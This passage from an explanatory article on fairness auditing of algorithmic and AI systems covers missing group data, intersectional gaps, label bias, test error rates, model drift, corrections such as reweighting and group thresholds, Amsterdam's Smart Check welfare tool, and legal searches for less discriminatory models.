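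| Share of high earners found, 2018 California survey data | 2.0 points | 0% | 70% | 30% | 2,711 |

None of these runs ended in the wrong verdict, although the auditor wrongly found a violation in two of 20 runs for another model. In the third row, the model broke the limit, but four audits in five couldn't establish that. If the auditor had been allowed only "pass" and "fail", those audits might well have been recorded as passes, because "no violation found" looks a lot like a pass.

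### People with no recorded group

Testers often don't know everyone's sex or race. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and 240 of them leave the question about their sex blank. Of the rest, the employer selects 152 of the 380 women and 190 of the 380 men. Among the people whose sex is known, the selection rates are therefore 40% for women and 50% for men, and the impact ratio is again 0.80.

Let s be the number selected out of a known members of a group, and x the number of applicants with no recorded group. The group's true selection rate must then lie between these limits:

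s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Both limits assume that all x people belong to the group. The lower limit is the group's selection rate if the employer rejected them all, and the upper limit is the rate if the employer selected them all. For women, the limits are 152/620 and 392/620, or 25% and 63%. For men, they are 31% and 69%.

An employer normally knows how many of the 240 it selected, and this narrows the range. If it selected 108 and rejected 132, the worst case for women is that all the rejected people were women and all the selected people were men. The rates would then be 30% for women and 61% for men, with an impact ratio of 0.49. In the opposite case, the rates would be 53% for women and 37% for men, with a ratio of 0.70 and men as the disadvantaged group, so the employer can't tell from its records which sex had the higher selection rate.

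Testing more applicants narrows a confidence interval, but it doesn't narrow these limits if the same share of people leave the question blank. The extremes are unlikely. If people skip the question for reasons unrelated to their chances, the true ratio will be near 0.80. But applicants who expect discrimination may be the ones who skip it, and the employer can't tell from the incomplete records whether that happened. The employer could find out more by following up with a random sample of the 240. It could also guess people's sex from their names, though that would introduce other errors.

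An auditor can also attribute too much to missing data. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) used US census survey data to simulate audits in which the auditor compares several ways of correcting a model and recommends one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels from the correction methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but repeating the audit with complete labels and a new random seed and sample changed it in 53.8%. An auditor who reported only the first figure would have mistaken ordinary instability for an effect of missing data. Tomar used the complete labels to measure the results, so the study does not show how much missing labels distort a measured disparity.

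### Groups that nobody compared

A system can treat men and women equally, and Black and white people equally, but still treat Black women badly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an extreme example, a system that selects every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. With 100 people in each combination, the result looks like this:

| | Men | Women | Selection rate by race |
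|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants selected | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White applicants selected | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Selection rate by sex | 50% | 50% | |

A system can have an impact ratio of 1.0 for both race and sex while never selecting Black women or white men. In a less extreme case, a system that selected 60% of Black men and white women, but 40% of Black women and white men, could still score 1.0 on each characteristic. The ratio between the combined race and sex groups would be 0.67.

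Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they trained models on real data by standard methods. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common methods of correcting models often equalise results for single characteristics while leaving substantial differences between combinations of them. In Tomar's study, when a correction narrowed the gap for race or sex, results for some combination of race and sex got worse in 69.9% of cases. But the same thing happened in 55.0% of comparable cases between two uncorrected models that differed only in the random seed and sample, which again suggests caution about the size of the effect.

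Testing combinations of characteristics is a remedy, but each added yes-or-no characteristic doubles the number of combinations, so seven produce 128. Spread evenly, 10,000 applicants would leave about 78 people in each, fewer than the 100 that produced an interval of 0.59 to 1.09. If a tester checked all 128 at the usual 5% significance level, about six would look unfair by chance even in a perfectly fair system.

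A tester who wants to report problems can limit false alarms with the method in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), which, in large samples, keeps their expected share among the flagged subgroups below a chosen level. For a tester who wants to give reassurance, *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) provides a set of limits that probably all hold at the same time. In one demonstration, Cherian and Candès checked how often a model's predicted range contained the true value in 1,275 overlapping slices of the data. They found with 95% confidence that the rate was at least 80.2% in every slice of a certain width, and at least 83.0% in every slice twice as wide. Such a pass is much more informative than a single overall figure, but it still covers only the groups tested.

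No imperfect system can pass a fairness test for every possible group, so Kearns and colleagues consider only groups that a simple rule can define from protected characteristics. They show that finding the worst-treated group is equivalent to a prediction problem. If a model can predict from those characteristics alone whom the system will select, the people it predicts will be selected form a group with an unusual selection rate.

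Finding a badly treated group is a prediction problem that is computationally hard in the worst case, so no known fast method is certain to succeed. Ordinary learning methods often work well anyway. Kearns and colleagues used them on community crime data to produce models with roughly equal false positive rates for every group that a weighted score of 18 characteristics could define. If a search finds a badly treated group, the tester can check the finding on new data. If it finds none, the method may still have missed one.

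### Errors in the recorded outcome

Tests of error rates, predictive values and calibration all assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, so a system can pass them by repeating errors in the records.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom need extra medical care. A clinic's records list all 200 in group A but only 100 in group B, perhaps because people in group B see a doctor less often. A developer trains a system that predicts the records perfectly.

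| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who need care | 200 | 200 |
| People recorded as needing care | 200 | 100 |
| People the system flags | 200 | 100 |
| False positive rate, according to the records | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate, according to the records | 0% | 0% |
| Positive predictive value, according to the records | 100% | 100% |
| Share of people in real need whom the system misses | 0% | 50% |

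The system misses half of the people in group B who need care, yet it passes every error-rate test and is calibrated in both groups. It can meet all of these criteria at once because it predicts its target perfectly, which is one of the two exceptions to the theorem that the fairness criteria conflict.

The selection rates differ, at 20% and 10%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.5. But a tester who trusts the records will dismiss this as a difference in need, because according to the records, twice as many people in group A need care.

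The test could even lead a buyer to reject a better system. Suppose a second system flags all 200 people in real need in each group. According to the records, 100 of its flags in group B are wrong. Its false positive rate is therefore 11% in group B and zero in group A, and its predictive value is 50% in group B and 100% in group A. A buyer comparing the two systems on these measures would choose the first system, which leaves 100 sick people without care.

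Only information from outside the records can reveal the problem, as when Obermeyer and colleagues compared hospital costs with laboratory results. This information need not be expensive to collect. If doctors examined 100 randomly chosen people from each group whom the records list as healthy, they would expect to find about 11 in need of care in group B and none in group A. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about software that outlines objects in pictures, such as medical images. Its method can detect moderate errors in one group's labels without correct labels for comparison, but it becomes less effective when the errors are severe. A small set of carefully checked labels gives direct confirmation.

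### How often a test gives the wrong answer

Nobody can count how often audits of real systems are right, because nobody knows for certain whether those systems are fair. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* by inventing cities in which they decided who was treated unfairly.

Each city had 800 residents, with a protected group concentrated in some neighbourhoods. In the unfair cities, people in those neighbourhoods were more likely to get a bad decision, such as a refused loan, than equally qualified people elsewhere. Decisions could also cluster by area for reasons unrelated to unfairness, such as the local job market. The test paired people with similar qualifications and counted the pairs in which the worse decision went to the person whose neighbourhood had more members of the protected group. It gave more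 weight to pairs from very different neighbourhoods.

Some of these pairs occur by chance, so even a fair city scores above zero. The tester therefore has to set a limit that only 5% of fair cities should exceed. Jafta and colleagues compared several ways of setting this limit in cities where decisions clustered for reasons other than unfairness.

| How the tester set the limit | What the tester knew about neighbourhoods and qualifications | Fair cities wrongly flagged | Unfair cities detected |
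|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed that fair decisions depend only on qualifications | True values | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| Borrowed a limit from cities without clustering | True values | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| Borrowed a limit from cities without clustering | Estimates | 9.2% | 27.4% |
| Calculated a limit for each city | True values | 6.2% | 43.8% |
| Calculated a limit for each city | Estimates | 3.4% | 22.4% |

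A real auditor has only estimates. Calculating the limit separately for each city controls the false alarms but loses a few detections, and the test then misses more than three-quarters of unfair cities. Jafta and colleagues conclude that a pass is only weak evidence of fairness.

Passing the test is weak evidence of fairness. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 cities are unfair to the degree simulated. The test in the last row would flag 112 of the unfair cities and 17 of the fair ones. A flagged city would be unfair 87% of the time, so failing the test would be strong evidence of unfairness. Of the 871 cities that passed, 388 would be unfair, so a pass would lower the chance of unfairness only from 50% to 45%. A fail is also less convincing when unfairness is rare. If only 100 of the 1,000 cities were unfair, most of the flagged cities would be fair.

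Two of the invented cities, which Jafta and colleagues chose as illustrations, show why a borrowed limit causes trouble.

| | City A (fair) | City B (unfair) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Borrowed limit | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |
| Verdict using the borrowed limit | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Limit calculated for the city | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Verdict using the city's own limit | Not flagged | Flagged |

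In city A, the clusters of bad decisions that were not caused by unfairness happened to overlap with the protected group's neighbourhoods, so a fair system scores higher there. A regulator who published a single national limit would have rejected the fair system and approved the unfair one.

More data doesn't correct a test that starts from a wrong assumption. When the tester assumed that fair decisions depend only on qualifications, the test wrongly flagged 11.0% of fair cities with 400 residents and 21.4% of those with 1,600. The larger samples made it easier to detect that decisions depended on something besides qualifications, which was true but had an innocent explanation.

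Someone also has to decide how much clustering to attribute to causes other than unfairness. When the tester allowed for finer local differences, the detection rate fell from 46.6% to 14.6%, even with the true values, because the allowance also absorbed some of the unfairness. Jafta and colleagues want regulators to set the allowance before anyone looks at the decisions, so that nobody can adjust it to get the verdict they want. These rates come from one city design and one strength of unfairness, and will differ in other tests.

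### Equal totals, unequal parts

An overall figure can also hide differences between types of job. Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, uses a commercial platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. An analyst turns the employer's requirements into search terms, the platform returns a list, and the analyst picks a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits about 497,000 entries from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Galdón-Clavell's firm, Eticas, sells audits, and the paper argues for more of them, so the firm has an interest in finding things that a simpler check would miss.

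Women made up 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates were less even, which an audit that compared only these percentages would have missed.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays less than €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Pays €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
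| Pays more than €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The gap between the sexes was widest among people aged 46 to 55, where 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women made the shortlist. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, were effectively absent from the data. They may never have registered, the searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the dataset. Comparing selection rates would not reveal their absence, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate.

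These figures are good evidence that the overall result was misleading, but weaker evidence of discrimination. The data include nothing about candidates' skills or experience, so the women and men in each row may have differed in ways that matter for the job. The same person can appear in many entries, which makes the sample less informative than one with the same number of different people. The agency doesn't systematically collect what happens after the shortlist, so even the reassuring hiring figure is based on incomplete records. Across all jobs, 11.89% of men made the shortlist, a higher share than in any of the three salary bands, so the bands must leave out many entries. Gender is missing from 24% of the records, the same share as in the example of the 1,000 applicants.

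Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the disparities came from the candidates, the platform or the analysts. The agency kept no record of which search terms its analysts used, and the vendor did not disclose how the platform matches people to vacancies. A test of the platform alone would not have detected any disparities the analysts caused.

### Results that go out of date

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates in Barcelona also changed, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 points in 2022. Part of this is arithmetic, since the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9% and lower rates leave less room for a gap. But the ratio between the rates also seems to have improved, from roughly 0.7 to nearly 0.9. Galdón-Clavell knows of no retraining or deliberate reform that would explain the change. An accurate audit in either year could therefore have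 given the wrong impression of the other.

A language model that a company rents from a provider may itself change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested models from five providers in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using 248,400 requests in total. Each request described a start-up and asked the model whether to invest and how much. The requests within each comparison differed only in the founder's name, the matching pronouns and the university.

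By the second round, the providers had retired two of the four models from the first, and the hosting company had withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. Only GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, was still available under the same name, and Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts. On average, it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more than other founders in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. An advantage for founders with French names over those with white American names had disappeared by 2026.

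The evidence for this change is solid for the overall pattern but not for individual differences. Facchini tracked nine differences between founders, and together they changed by more than chance would explain. But no single change was significant once the analysis corrected for testing nine differences and allowed for the small number of names (36). Facchini also can't determine what caused the change, because the 2025 responses don't record which model version produced them.

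The largest effect in the study was the advantage of an elite university, which is not a protected characteristic and might be defended by an investor. Facchini chose this effect because it was large enough to follow over time. It appeared in all 16 runs of the main comparison, so testers can still use an old audit to decide where to look.

An earlier audit may not show what to measure in a newer model. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders more often than others, by seven percentage points, and gave those it funded €30,435 more. In its successor, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points, while the gap in amounts shrank to €9,403. Someone who repeated the first audit but looked only at the amounts would have reported a big improvement.

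Results can also change within weeks. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave elite founders an advantage of €36,709. Five weeks later, under the same model name, the advantage was about €34,000 larger. Facchini repeated each run only once, so the increase could be normal variation between runs.

The providers' stated notice periods for retiring a model range from none to six months. In both cases where Facchini could compare the policy with what happened, the provider gave less notice than it had promised. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026 and announced this in a changelog. An employer who had commissioned an audit of Gemini 3.7 Flash would have been using Gemini 3.8 Flash from that day, perhaps without noticing. A company that runs its own copy of a model avoids this problem, but its pool of applicants can still change,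 as Barcelona's may have done.

### What an auditor can see

Auditors from outside a company often see only a system's final answers, and each answer may cost money. More detailed output sometimes helps. In the California selection-rate audit described earlier, Pitsiorlas and colleagues cut the average number of people tested from 2,349 to 708 by using the model's raw scores instead of its yes-or-no decisions. But a gap in scores can differ from a gap in decisions. In comparisons of how many high earners a model found, raw scores did not consistently help, and for the California model they made a usually clear result mostly inconclusive.

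Choosing the questions carefully can reduce the number needed even further. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) train two stand-in models that roughly reproduce the audited system's answers so far, one with the largest gap between groups that those answers allow and the other with the smallest. The auditor next submits the texts on which the two models disagree most, so the answers quickly narrow the range of possible gaps.

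Hartmann and colleagues tried this method on a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately biased. They measured how much better it ranked hateful comments above harmless ones for one group than for another. To get the average error in this estimate below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, they needed 144 requests, compared with 5,956 when they sampled evenly from each group. For a commercial model that guessed people's occupations from biographies, the figures were 340 and 1,748. They could see when the error fell below 0.02 because they already knew the right answer, which a real auditor would not. The method also needs texts with correct labels, so it can't find errors in the labels.

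An organisation under audit may also influence what the auditor sees, for instance by choosing which data to hand over.

### What a pass and a fail support

A pass and a fail therefore support different conclusions, and both depend on what the tester measured.

| Test | What a pass supports | What a fail supports |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | The groups compared had similar rates overall, to within the margin of error and the limits set by missing data | The rates differ, if the gap is too large for chance; the reason may or may not be fair |
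| Error rates or predictive values | The system's mistakes, as judged by the records, fall about equally on each group | The mistakes fall unequally, or the records are wrong; different base rates may explain the gap |
| Calibration | A score matches the recorded frequency in each group tested | The same score means different things for different groups, if the records are right |
| Search for badly treated combinations | The search found no large gap among the groups it could define | A particular combination does worse, if new data confirm it |
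| Changing only a name or similar signal | Any effect of that signal, in that format, is probably smaller than the test could detect | The signal itself changes decisions, which is strong evidence of unequal treatment |
| Checking the records against an independent measure | The records are about equally accurate for each group, by that measure | The records understate or overstate the outcome for one group, so tests that rely on them are unsafe |
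| Any of these tests, some time later | The version tested met the limit on that date, for the people it then assessed | The version tested had the problem on that date; a newer one may have it in a different form |

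## Correcting a system after a test finds a disparity

When a test finds a disparity that a developer can't justify, the best remedy is often to change what the system predicts. The hospital software, for example, could predict illness instead of cost. Developers can also make statistical corrections by reweighting the records before training, adding a constraint to the training, or applying different thresholds to different groups afterwards. Someone still has to choose which disparity each correction should reduce, and a correction that works on old records may fail on new applicants.

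### Reweighting, constraints and thresholds

Reweighting gives some records more influence on training than others. Suppose a benefits office has 200 files from past investigations, 100 from each of two groups, and investigators found errors in 60 of group A's files and 40 of group B's. Half the files contain errors, so if errors were unrelated to group, each group would have 50 files with errors and 50 without. Each file's weight is the expected number of files with the same group and result, divided by the actual number.

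| Files | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, with errors | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Group A, without errors | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Group B, with errors | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Group B, without errors | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |

In training, a wrong prediction on a file with a weight of 1.25 counts as one and a quarter mistakes. An input that only reveals a person's group no longer helps to predict errors because, after weighting, half of each group's files contain errors. The system can still use inputs that predict errors within each group, such as a missing bank statement, so it will still flag more people in group A if more of them have missing statements.

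Reweighting takes little effort, and the finished system can run without data on anyone's group. Its effect on accuracy depends on why the records show more errors in group A. If investigators were harsher on group A, the weights undo some of the distortion. If group A really did make more errors, the weighted data misrepresent the groups' real error rates, so the system will tend to miss errors in group A and flag too many people in group B.

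A constraint changes what the training tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises prediction error, but a developer can add a penalty for disparity, as Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) do in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*. The training then minimises:

error + λ × disparity

Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of people and has a gap of 20 percentage points between groups, while another is wrong about 12% and has a gap of 5 points. If λ is 0.1, the first model has the lower total of error plus λ times the gap, 0.12 against 0.125. If λ is 0.2, the second model has the lower total, 0.13 against 0.14. In choosing λ, the developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for each point of reduction in the gap. A stricter method rules out every model whose gap exceeds a set limit.

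The most direct correction is to set a different score threshold for each group. A lender might approve applicants from one group who score at least 0.70 and applicants from another who score at least 0.65. The lender can work out from existing data which thresholds would equalise a chosen rate, and can change them without retraining the model. But the lender has to know each applicant's group, and two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because they belong to different groups.

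That difference in treatment may itself be unlawful. The law firm Relman Colfax monitored an online lender's model for more than three years. Its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), explains that under US lending and housing law, using a protected characteristic as a variable in a credit model is disparate treatment, with limited exceptions. This applies even if the model has no disparate impact. A threshold that depends on race seems to fall under the same ban. For hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

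Reweighting and penalties are easier to defend because they use the characteristic only during training, but they still carry legal risk. Cen and colleagues note that employers may avoid looking for less discriminatory methods because they fear the kind of suit New Haven lost after discarding its promotion exam.

### When one group's gain is another's loss

If the number of places is fixed, a correction that gives one group more places must give another group fewer. An employer that interviews 60 men and 40 women can reach 50 of each only by turning away ten men it would have interviewed. Their complaint is weak if the model had overrated them, and stronger if it had not. A lender, by contrast, can approve additional people if it accepts the extra risk.

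Some corrections make one group worse off without helping anyone. Suppose a clinic's software misses 10% of cancers in one group and 20% in another. The clinic could equalise these false negative rates by making the software miss 20% in both groups, but no patient in the second group would be better off.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The best-documented trial of a correction in a working public system involved Smart Check, a tool Amsterdam began designing in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. They find no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable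 groups.

Most of the figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gave the journalists its code and ran their tests on its own data, but returned only totals because of privacy law. It could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, although the differences did not change the overall findings.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system, explains that one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the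 final decision.

The city consulted widely, and its Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded it to drop some inputs, including age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the project, arguing that the system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city chose to measure fairness by the share of each whole group that the system wrongly flagged, rather than by the false positive rate. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that every group should bear an equal share of that harm. The measure is also practical, because an office can calculate it by following up only the people it flags.

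Lighthouse calculated four measures for the first model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that the base rates, as labeled by the investigators, were about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. With those base rates, lowering the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.70% would have met the city's criterion, but the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones.

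The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing them. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among the applications that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from non-Western applicants and more to those from Western ones. Among the rest, it did the reverse. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. In internal tests, it also seemed to be 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

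Lighthouse Reports found that the correction made the share of flags that were wrong more unequal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other people, and the correction widened this gap. The city had not checked how the model treated parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could treat nationalities equally overall and still be unfair to, for example, migrant women.

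The city then piloted the system on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. (The city's register dates the pilot from April to July, and Lighthouse from June to August.) This time women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The system also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one.

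In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project's manager had wanted about another year to improve the system. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

Caseworkers, whom the city had found to be biased, went back to selecting applications. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that this was also a decision to use a biased process. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, but had wanted the city to deal with problems such as the rising cost of living instead of building the system.

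### Why the bias changed direction

The threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training files had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients. A threshold that suited the training files would therefore flag far too many ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports argues that the city could easily have raised the threshold, but finds the change in the direction of the bias harder to explain.

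But a poor threshold can reverse a gap. Suppose a system wrongly gives scores above 0.7 to 5% of men and 3% of women, and scores above 0.5 to 10% of men and 12% of women. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 would change the group with the higher rate of wrong flags from men to women. The city could have tested this explanation by recalculating the gaps at several thresholds.

The city had also trained the model on people already chosen for investigation, then used it on everyone who applied. Having several registered addresses might suggest a problem among people already under suspicion but only a few house moves among everyone else. This change could affect men and women differently. It would fit the results better than the idea that the reweighting went too far. Overcorrection could explain the reversal for nationality, but it less easily explains the one for sex, which the city had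 not tried to correct. But Lighthouse does not identify which differences between the applicants mattered.

Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would then be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from 0.93 to 1.62, so the true rates could be equal. If the system had wrongly flagged about twice as many people, the interval would be about 1.01 to 1.47, which only just excludes equal rates. Chance could therefore reasonably explain part of the gap between men and women, but not why the system flagged so many people.

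When base rates differ, the theorems about conflicting criteria rule out only exact equality on all the measures at once. A more accurate model can still reduce all the gaps together. The theorems therefore don't show that the failure in this case was inevitable, though it is often read that way. Lighthouse, for example, describes it as "mathematically guaranteed" that reducing bias on one measure will increase it on another when base rates differ.

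Among 1,000 Dutch applicants, the first model would correctly flag 209 and wrongly flag 137. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would correctly flag 354 and wrongly flag 177. Suppose better inputs raised the correct flags on Dutch applicants to 260 and reduced the wrong flags to 100 for Dutch applicants and 110 for non-Dutch applicants. Every gap between the two groups would shrink, even though the base rates would stay the same.

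| Measure | Gap in the first model | Gap with better inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 10.4 points |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 6.3 points | 4.1 points |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 4.0 points | 1.0 point |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 8.4 points |

The city may not have had any such inputs. But it was trying to satisfy only one criterion, which no theorem rules out. The pilot failed on the measure the city had chosen because a correction that worked on earlier data did not work on the new applicants.

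### Equally accurate models with different disparities

A company can sometimes reduce a disparity without losing accuracy by retraining the system and choosing an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity. Training involves some chance, such as which records the developer samples, so repeating it produces models that make different mistakes. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
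|---|---|---|
| Suitable men selected | 50 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Unsuitable men selected | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Suitable women selected | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Unsuitable women selected | 0 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Selection rates for men and women | 60% and 40% | 50% and 50% |

Both models are wrong about 20 of the 200 applicants, but only the first has a gap in selection rates.

This could decide a disparate-impact case, because the last step is to determine whether the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. Someone suing an employer that used Model 1 could point to Model 2. Lending and housing law have a similar test. The law is less clear about how good the alternative has to be. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) finds that some lower courts require one that is "equally effective", while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective". Courts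 have also accepted that an alternative may involve some administrative cost.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows why a claimant shouldn't win just by producing a model that performs better on existing data. For example, a rule could approve everyone in the lender's old records who repaid, and everyone who has applied since. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and have no disparity among the new applicants, but it would be useless for anyone who applies tomorrow. Developers normally guard against such rules by testing a model on data they didn't use to build it, but in court the claimant may already have used all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate in future and to have a significantly smaller disparity.

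Evidence from after the launch is useful for deciding which model a company should use next, but it is a poor basis for blaming the company for its original choice. A company might find two models that look the same in testing and pick one arbitrarily. If the other would have had a smaller disparity among the people who later applied, a claimant can point to it, although the company had no way to know this when it chose.

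A company might also argue that no alternative exists. Different base rates do limit how accurate a system without any disparity can be, and Laufer and colleagues calculate that limit. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, of whom 500 and 200 are suitable. A model's score is the share of suitable people it selects minus the share of unsuitable people it selects. A perfect model scores 100%, but it selects 50% of the first group and 20% of the second, a gap of 30 points. The least damaging way to close the gap is to also select 300 unsuitable people from the second group. They make up 23% of the 1,300 unsuitable applicants in both groups, so the score falls to 77%.

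Any model that scores 77% or less therefore has an alternative that does at least as well without a disparity. One such model selects 80% of the suitable people and 140 of the 1,300 unsuitable people, and scores 69%. But the alternative is only theoretical, because constructing it requires knowing who is suitable. The result weakens the claim that a disparity is mathematically necessary, but it does not give the company a better model.

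Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally hard in general, but that a company with full information about the population can efficiently get as close to that model as it likes. A company that fails to find a large improvement therefore can't blame computational difficulty alone.

They also tried a simple search. They retrained a model 100 times on different samples or with different random settings, chose the version with the smallest gap on one set of data, and tested it on another. When they predicted income, the gap fell by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and 1 or less for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. The random forests also became slightly more useful, but the logistic regression became less useful. On a smaller set of German credit data, which already had little disparity,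 the search did not significantly reduce the gap.

In the income tests, the chosen model had the smallest gap on new data 30% to 73% of the time, depending on the method. A company that searches in good faith will therefore reject some models that later prove less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues argue that punishing companies for this may be a mistake.

### How long to search, and how a claimant could

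Companies complain that a duty to search for less discriminatory models has no clear end. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) propose a stopping rule in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. Suppose the best model so far has a gap of 10 percentage points, and the results imply that the next model has at most a 2% chance of improving on it. An improvement can remove at most the whole gap, so the expected gain is at most 0.2 points. The company can stop when the expected gain is no longer worth the cost of training another model, and can show the calculation to a court.

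Hays and colleagues trained about 4 million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The models' disparities often varied by about 20%, while their accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent on average. These results come from samples of 3,000 records. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands, so their models would probably differ less and retraining would help less.

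A claimant has a harder task than the company because she has to prove that an alternative exists, usually without the company's model, data or computers. Cen and colleagues propose a method intended to let her do this without building the alternative herself. She trains several small models with different penalties for disparity, then plots the lowest prediction error she can achieve at each level of disparity. She uses a formula to extend this curve to models as large as the company's. If the company's model is well above the curve, a model with a smaller disparity and no more error should be possible.

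The formula has seven unknown constants, so a claimant might need as few as seven small models. She would also need a small sample of the company's data and estimates of the size of its model and training set, which a court might order the company to provide. The method matched the results closely in tests, but those tests used only artificial data, and several curves could fit the same results. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that courts may not accept the method as proof. It could still help a claimant persuade a judge to order access to the company's model.

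### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, a US lending platform, relies partly on applicants' education to predict whether they will repay. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that the company charged people more if they had attended certain colleges that serve minority students. Upstart disputed this but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax examine its model. Outside researchers rarely get to examine a commercial lending model this way.

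The monitor found no evidence that any individual input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, though its method could not rule out proxies that the model creates by combining inputs. It also found that Black applicants were approved at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. The monitor did not treat this gap as proof of discrimination and noted that such gaps are not unusual in credit models, but under its method the gap required a search for a less discriminatory alternative.

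The monitor's third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), identifies an alternative model that would probably have been good enough for Upstart's business and had a smaller disparity for Black applicants. But Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor recommended using the same search procedure on future versions.

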